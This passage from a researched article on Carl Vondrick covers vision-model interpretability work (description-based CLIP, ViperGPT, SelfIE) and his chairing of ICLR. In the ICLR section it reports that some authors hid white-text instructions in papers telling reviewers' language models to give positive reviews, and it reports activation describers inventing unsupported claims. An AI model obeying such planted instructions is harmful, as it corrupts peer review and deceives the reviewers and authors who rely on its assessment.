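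The larger disagreement was about an attacker who knows of the defense. Mao and colleagues argued that an attacker who ignores the repair lets it work, while one who keeps $\mathcal{L}_s$ low enough to leave nothing to repair uses up part of the permitted change and weakens the attack on the classifier. In their experiments, the attacker did best by ignoring the defense. Croce and colleagues instead targeted the classifier's answer after the repair. They approximated how a change to the incoming image would affect that answer, and averaged over 16 runs to cancel out the randomness. Accuracy with the repair fell to 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the same classifier without any repair under a comparable attack.

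Croce and colleagues processed 50 images at a time instead of 512 so that the test would fit on one graphics chip. The smaller batch could have weakened the defense, but it probably didn't matter much, since accuracy under the weaker kind of attack was 63.9%, almost exactly the 63.83% in the original paper. A one-point loss is too small to show that the repair does harm. The repair seems to help by a few points against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but not against one who does, and it makes classification 407 times slower. The other eight defenses in the evaluation also fell short of their reported accuracy.

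Mao and colleagues had also offered a theorem, but it shows only that restoring the image's structure raises the upper limit on accuracy, which a classifier may not reach.

### Classifying by description, and the random-words objection

Vision-language models gave the lab a more direct way to show a classifier's reasons. CLIP, the best known of them, scores how well a sentence fits an image. To classify a photograph, a program usually compares it with one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a hen", and picks the category with the highest score, but the score doesn't show why that category fits.

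Menon and Vondrick, in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2023), first asked the language model GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each category. They then averaged CLIP's scores over the answers:

$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

$D(c)$ is the list of features for category $c$, and $\phi(d,x)$ is the score for feature $d$ and image $x$. Suppose the three sentences for a hen, "hen, which has a red comb", "hen, which has feathers" and "hen, which has a short beak", score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, for an average of 0.28. If the sentences for a duck score 0.21, 0.24 and 0.21, for an average of 0.22, the program classifies the image as a hen. A person can see from the separate scores which features led to the result, and can add a category or remove a biased feature by editing the list. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose by roughly three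 to five percentage points, depending on the size of the CLIP model.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's features with random words and strings of characters. When they averaged over many such sentences, CLIP's accuracy improved about as much as it had with real features. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging many wordings, which reduces the effect of any single one.

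This also weakens the explanation. Every sentence contains the category's name, so a high score for "hen, which has a red comb" may come almost entirely from the word "hen". CLIP may still use the comb, but accuracy is poor evidence that it does. Roth and colleagues did find that the language model's knowledge helps at a coarser level. Specifying that the categories are dog breeds, for instance, keeps CLIP from taking "boxer" to mean an athlete.

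A later paper from the lab partly meets the objection, though it is not a direct reply. In *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024) left out the category names, so classification relied on the features alone. A language model repeatedly rewrites the feature lists, and the program keeps the versions that classify best. On closely related species of plants and animals, this method beat earlier ones that used the names. However, the search needs labelled images, which the 2023 method did not.

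### ViperGPT: answering by writing a program

Lists of features suit questions like "what is this?", but many questions about images take several steps to answer. In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) had a language model write a short Python program for each question and then ran the program. Surís and Menon contributed equally to the paper.

One of their examples is a photograph of two children at a table with eight muffins, and the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" The language model, OpenAI's Codex, does not see the photograph. It receives the question and a list of commands it may use, with instructions for each: find every object of a given kind, check a property, estimate depth, put a simple question to a vision-language model, and so on. In simplified form, it writes:

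```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
return len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

When the program runs, `find` calls an existing object detector, which returns eight boxes for the muffins and two for the children. Python divides eight by two and returns 4. No part of the system needed training for this kind of question. On GQA, a test of multi-step questions, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, one of the vision-language models it can call. Systems trained on GQA's own examples had already passed 60%.

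The program is a better explanation than a list of feature scores because it produces the answer. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the detector missed a muffin or the program divided the wrong numbers. But the program doesn't show what happens inside the detector.

Another limit of the design is that Codex writes the whole program before the image has been processed. If the detector misses both children, the muffin program divides by zero. CAViAR (2025), which Menon and Vondrick built for video with researchers including Cordelia Schmid, replaces the fixed program with an agent. As Menon describes it, the language model calls one video tool, then uses the result to choose the next step. A separate critic learns to distinguish successful sequences of steps from unsuccessful ones. Together, they achieved state-of-the-art results on complex video questions. People can still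 read the steps, but they can no longer inspect the full plan before it runs.

### SelfIE: a language model describes its own representations

In both ViperGPT and CAViAR, the language model that chooses the steps is itself opaque. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, tried to read such a model's internal representations by having the same model put them into words. Haozhe Chen was the first author. The method takes two runs:

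1. The model, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat in the experiments, processes an ordinary prompt. The program saves the representation at one word and one layer.
2. The model starts again with a request to summarize a message. The message consists of five meaningless placeholders.
3. At the third layer, the program overwrites the placeholders with the saved representation.
4. The model continues as usual and generates a summary, one word at a time.

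Language models tend to keep going once they have started a sentence. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the representation may have contained only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word $t_i$ by how much the inserted representation $h$ raised its probability, given the request $I$ and the words already generated:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

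If "Everest" has a probability of 0.7 with the representation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.69. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.9 either way, because it follows "popular tourist", its score is zero.

The group tested the descriptions on 3,400 passages from a text game by asking which of two states an object was in. SelfIE gave the correct state in about 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice, and was more accurate on representations from later layers. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads representations directly, did about as well after training on 100 labelled examples, while SelfIE needed none. Chen and colleagues also used the descriptions to edit the model. They adjusted a single layer to avoid representations with harmful descriptions, which cut the success rate of a prompt injection, text that tricks a model into a harmful answer, by 84.66%.

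Later tests have been less favorable. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found that SelfIE's output depends heavily on how much the program scales the inserted vector. For one internal feature that responds to event-handling code, three scales produced fluent descriptions of a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting, all wrong in ways a reader could not detect from the wording.

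Pepper and colleagues fixed much of this by training a small adapter that transforms the vector before insertion, leaving the language model unchanged. In a test of identifying which Wikipedia topic a representation came from, the correct topic ranked first 1.3% of the time with plain SelfIE and 93.7% with the best adapter. An adapter with only 4,097 adjustable numbers reached 79.4%. The 1.3% may understate how well the original method works, since this test used a much smaller model and inserted the vector at the input instead of the third layer. The gap was narrower on a 70-billion-parameter model, where texts written from SelfIE's descriptions activated the right internal feature 48.1% of the time, against 69.7% with an adapter.

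The adapter also did better than plain SelfIE at finding unspoken steps in reasoning. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may internally represent Plato without naming him. Across 500 such prompts, plain SelfIE produced the hidden name at least once in 56.4% of cases, and the adapter in 91.0%. "At least once" is a generous standard, because the researchers sampled ten descriptions at every layer and word. Even where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in only 0.38% of plain SelfIE's descriptions and 4.26% of the adapter's, so someone who did not already know to look for it could easily miss it.

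A correct description may still reveal little about the model's internal state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both Patchscopes, which is closely related to SelfIE, and a method that trains the describing model. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the trained method averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also scored 64% when it read the original text without access to any representations, so such tests can't show that a method reads anything beyond the prompt.

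Li and colleagues then trained one model on biographies of invented people and had a second model, which had not been trained on them, describe the first one's representations. Both methods scored zero on all six facts tested. In the reverse case, where only the describing model had been trained on the biographies, Patchscopes gave "correct" answers 24% to 50% of the time, although the representations could not have contained those facts. SelfIE uses one model for both jobs, so this mismatch cannot arise, but that also makes it hard to tell whether a fact was in the saved representation or the model added it while generating the description.

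Training the describer has not removed the problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that models trained to answer questions about representations still hallucinate and give vague answers. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four describers that Anthropic had released. Another language model could use their descriptions to answer questions about the original text with 79% to 86% accuracy, yet more than 75% of the individual claims had no support in that text or contradicted it. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about somebody's real name, but offered three other names. Some unsupported claims may also reflect things the model inferred without reading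 them, as with Plato, and comparing the claims with the text alone cannot distinguish these from inventions.

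## Honors, leadership of ICLR and public statements

Vondrick lists the first four of these honors in his curriculum vitae of March 2024. The fifth came three months later.

| Year | Honor | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship | Supports promising graduate students in science and engineering |
| 2015 | Google PhD Fellowship in Machine Perception | Supports doctoral research in that field |
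| 2021 | NSF CAREER Award, $550,000 | Funds early-career faculty who combine research and teaching |
| 2021 | Toyota Research Institute Young Faculty Award, $750,000 | Funds research by early-career professors, in his case on vision for home robots |
| 2024 | PAMI Young Researcher Award, $3,000 | Recognizes a distinguished contribution to computer vision within seven years of the PhD |

He also won Amazon Research Awards in 2018 and 2024, worth $170,000 in total, and was a finalist for the best paper prize at CVPR in 2018.

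The PAMI award is worth the least money, but it is the one that honors finished research. The engineering society IEEE gives it every year through its Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence (PAMI) Technical Committee. According to the committee's *PAMI Young Researcher Award*, a senior researcher must nominate the candidate, and two referees from other institutions must be able to assess the work. CVPR (2024) announced Vondrick and Angjoo Kanazawa as the winners on June 19, without naming particular papers. Vondrick had finished his PhD in 2017, so this was probably his last year of eligibility. Deva Ramanan, his adviser at Irvine, had won in 2012.

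### AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Several anonymous reviewers score each paper, and the authors reply in a written discussion called the rebuttal. An area chair then weighs the reviews and replies and recommends a decision. ICLR publishes its reviews and discussions on the website OpenReview. The program chairs run the selection of papers, and the general chair is responsible for the whole conference.

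Vondrick was senior program chair of ICLR 2025. Submissions rose by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, to about 2.4 times the 2023 number. Reviewers had more to read, and authors increasingly complained about the quality of the reviews. James Zou, an associate program chair, and his team tested whether AI could help. Vondrick and the other program chairs signed both the announcement of the test and its published results.

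Zou's team built a program from several language models to check reviews before authors could see them. It looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then sent suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them. The program could not edit reviews, and people made every decision about the papers.

The team randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. ICLR reported that 18,946 reviews in the first group received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, or about 5,000, and adopted 12,222 suggestions. Reviewers in the control group could also revise, but did so much less often. In a blind comparison, machine learning researchers judged that the feedback had improved the review in 89% of cases.

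Reviewers who revised added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to revise and may already have been more conscientious. Comparing the two whole groups gives better evidence, because reviews were assigned to them at random. Authors wrote 48 more words in reply to reviews in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote longer answers in turn. The feedback therefore led to more discussion, though not necessarily better discussion.

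Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Zou's team considered this consistent with its aim of improving the discussion, not arguing for or against papers. The result does not show whether decisions improved, because the acceptance rate would also stay the same if the feedback helped some papers and hurt as many others.

### Rules on AI at ICLR 2026

Vondrick was general chair of ICLR 2026, and Bharath Hariharan of Cornell was senior program chair, according to ICLR's *2026 Organizing Committee*. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions. The organizers desk-rejected 779 of them for breaking rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408. Its published acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions. It accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

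The program chairs had required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for whatever the models produced. The rules did not forbid research done entirely by AI, but ICLR required a human author to take responsibility for it. Reviewers could use a model to improve their wording, but if they broke the confidentiality of an unpublished paper in doing so, they risked having all their own submissions rejected.

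Some authors had begun hiding instructions to language models in their papers, such as white text on a white background asking for a positive review. The program chairs treated this as attempted collusion. If a reviewer's model followed the instructions, the chairs held both the author and the reviewer accountable, because the author had asked for a favorable review and the reviewer had supplied one.

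In November 2025, some authors withdrew their papers because they believed AI had written the reviews, The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* reported. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a reward to anyone who could scan the submissions for AI-generated text, and Pangram Labs, which makes detection software, did so. The software classified 21% of 75,800 reviews, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Hariharan said reviewers had an average of five papers to review in two weeks, far more than in the past.

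Errors by the detector probably explain little of the 21%. When Pangram ran its software on reviews from 2022, it wrongly classified only about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. At that rate, it would misclassify about 76 of the 75,800 reviews, although the rate comes from the company's own test. The papers themselves contained less AI text; 9% had more than half AI content, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

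On November 19, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to find suspicious papers but would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. It also warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

The program chairs then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs took this into account when judging a review's quality. ICLR later said it would stop using reviewers area chairs had repeatedly flagged for poor work. This approach protected people who had used AI only to polish sound judgments, but it also meant that a competent review written by AI could still count.

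Invented references were easier to prove. A program extracted the references from each paper and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, but let authors appeal. For the next conference, ICLR required every paper to include a section on AI use.

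### The leak of reviewers' names

On November 27, 2025, while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug in about an hour, but by then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, and the data were circulating online. The next morning, the organizers found that a commenter had publicly named the reviewers on 600 papers.

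ICLR's program chairs and general chair reported in a statement that there had been attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. Outsiders had also harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. People might have known of the bug since November 11, so any score that changed during the discussion was open to suspicion.

The organizers froze the discussion and restored all reviews and scores to what they had been before it began. They also gave every paper a new area chair, so that nobody could use the leaked names to pressure the person deciding. The new area chairs could still read the authors' replies and the discussion from before the freeze, and had to judge how the discussion would have ended. They had until January 6 and could consult two colleagues on difficult papers.

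The case against the reset is that it also erased honest changes. An author might have run new experiments and persuaded a reviewer to raise a score, and the reset would have undone the increase. This matters most for borderline papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), which analyzed the conference's two previous years, found that rebuttals can help such papers. It also found that the best predictors of a score change were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' ratings. Reviewers therefore seem to have been influencing one another as well as responding to the authors, which makes the lost scores look a little less valuable.

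The organizers acknowledged the disruption, especially for people in the middle of productive discussions. They argued that leaving the scores as they stood would have damaged the reputation of every paper at the conference and encouraged future attacks. Restarting with new reviewers would have been simpler, but they thought the workload would be unreasonable and expected a restart to disrupt other conferences. They added that area chairs never rely on scores alone.

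ICLR later found that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This is some evidence that the new area chairs did well on average, but it can't show whether a particular paper was wrongly rejected. The timing caused much of the difficulty. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for conferences on language technology, reported in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) that the same bug had very little effect there because nearly all its reviews were already final.

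OpenReview and ICLR banned the person who spread the names. The organizers also rejected the papers of ICLR members who they found had colluded with, threatened or harassed others.

### Public statements

Vondrick's public comments are mostly about his own research. His program that forecast hugs and handshakes from television brought him wide attention in 2016, including coverage by CNN and NPR and a clip on Stephen Colbert's show.

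That year, he gave an interview to RE-WORK before its November summit. He argued that labels would limit machine intelligence more than computing power would, because computing power was growing exponentially while accuracy usually rose only with the logarithm of the number of labels. If every tenfold increase in labels added five percentage points, for example, going from one million labels to ten million would take nine million new ones, and the next five points would take another 90 million. He therefore expected that within five years machines would learn with much less human supervision and combine several kinds of data, such as images and sound.

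Both predictions held up well. By 2021, CLIP had learned to connect images and text from captions already on the web, and language models were learning from unlabelled text. But as the need for labels eased, computing power became a greater constraint.

In the same interview, Vondrick was enthusiastic about home machines that would monitor people's behavior and help them live more healthily. He liked cameras for this because people would not have to wear a sensor or enter data. He did not know whether vision programs would completely replace doctors or farmers, but thought they could give people better information.

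On November 28, 2016, Robohub's *Generating predictive videos using deep-learning* quoted Vondrick as saying that anyone who can predict the future "must have understood something about the present." The word "something" is important, because even the much more realistic generators that came later captured little physics. He also predicted that training on video would let vision systems recognize objects and scenes "without any supervision".

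By June 28, 2021, Vondrick was describing the hyperbolic forecasting model as a step toward machines that predict human behavior better and so coordinate their actions with ours (Evarts, 2021, *AI Learns to Predict Human Behavior from Videos*). He saw possible uses in self-driving cars and assistive technology, but said that "human behavior is often surprising" and that the group still had to check that the model worked outside the lab.

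On April 18, 2022, Vondrick spoke about preventing machines from listening. In *Concerned Your Smartphone Is Spying on You?*, Evarts (2022) described a system by his student Mia Chiquier, with Mao and Vondrick, that plays a quiet sound to confuse speech recognition software. The sound works like an adversarial example, but speech changes too quickly for a program to process a word and then calculate how to disguise it, so the system uses the last two seconds of speech to predict a sound that will disrupt what comes next.

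Vondrick said that the main difficulty was speed, and that the system kept a rogue microphone from correctly hearing words 80% of the time. It worked without information about the microphone's location or software, but at that point only for English. It protected against software more than against people, since the researchers kept the sound quiet enough for others in the room to follow the conversation, and a person listening to a recording could probably follow it too.

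In Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Engineers Use Psychology, Physics, and Geometry to Make Robots More Intelligent*, an undated article from about 2023, Vondrick said, "Some of the hardest problems for artificial intelligence are the easiest for humans." In the article's example, a toddler knows that a soda can is still in the refrigerator after the door closes, but most vision programs lose track of it. His group trained a network on many videos to predict how a scene would look later, so that it would learn that hidden objects usually reappear.

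None of these interviews and articles includes a statement by Vondrick on AI risk or regulation.
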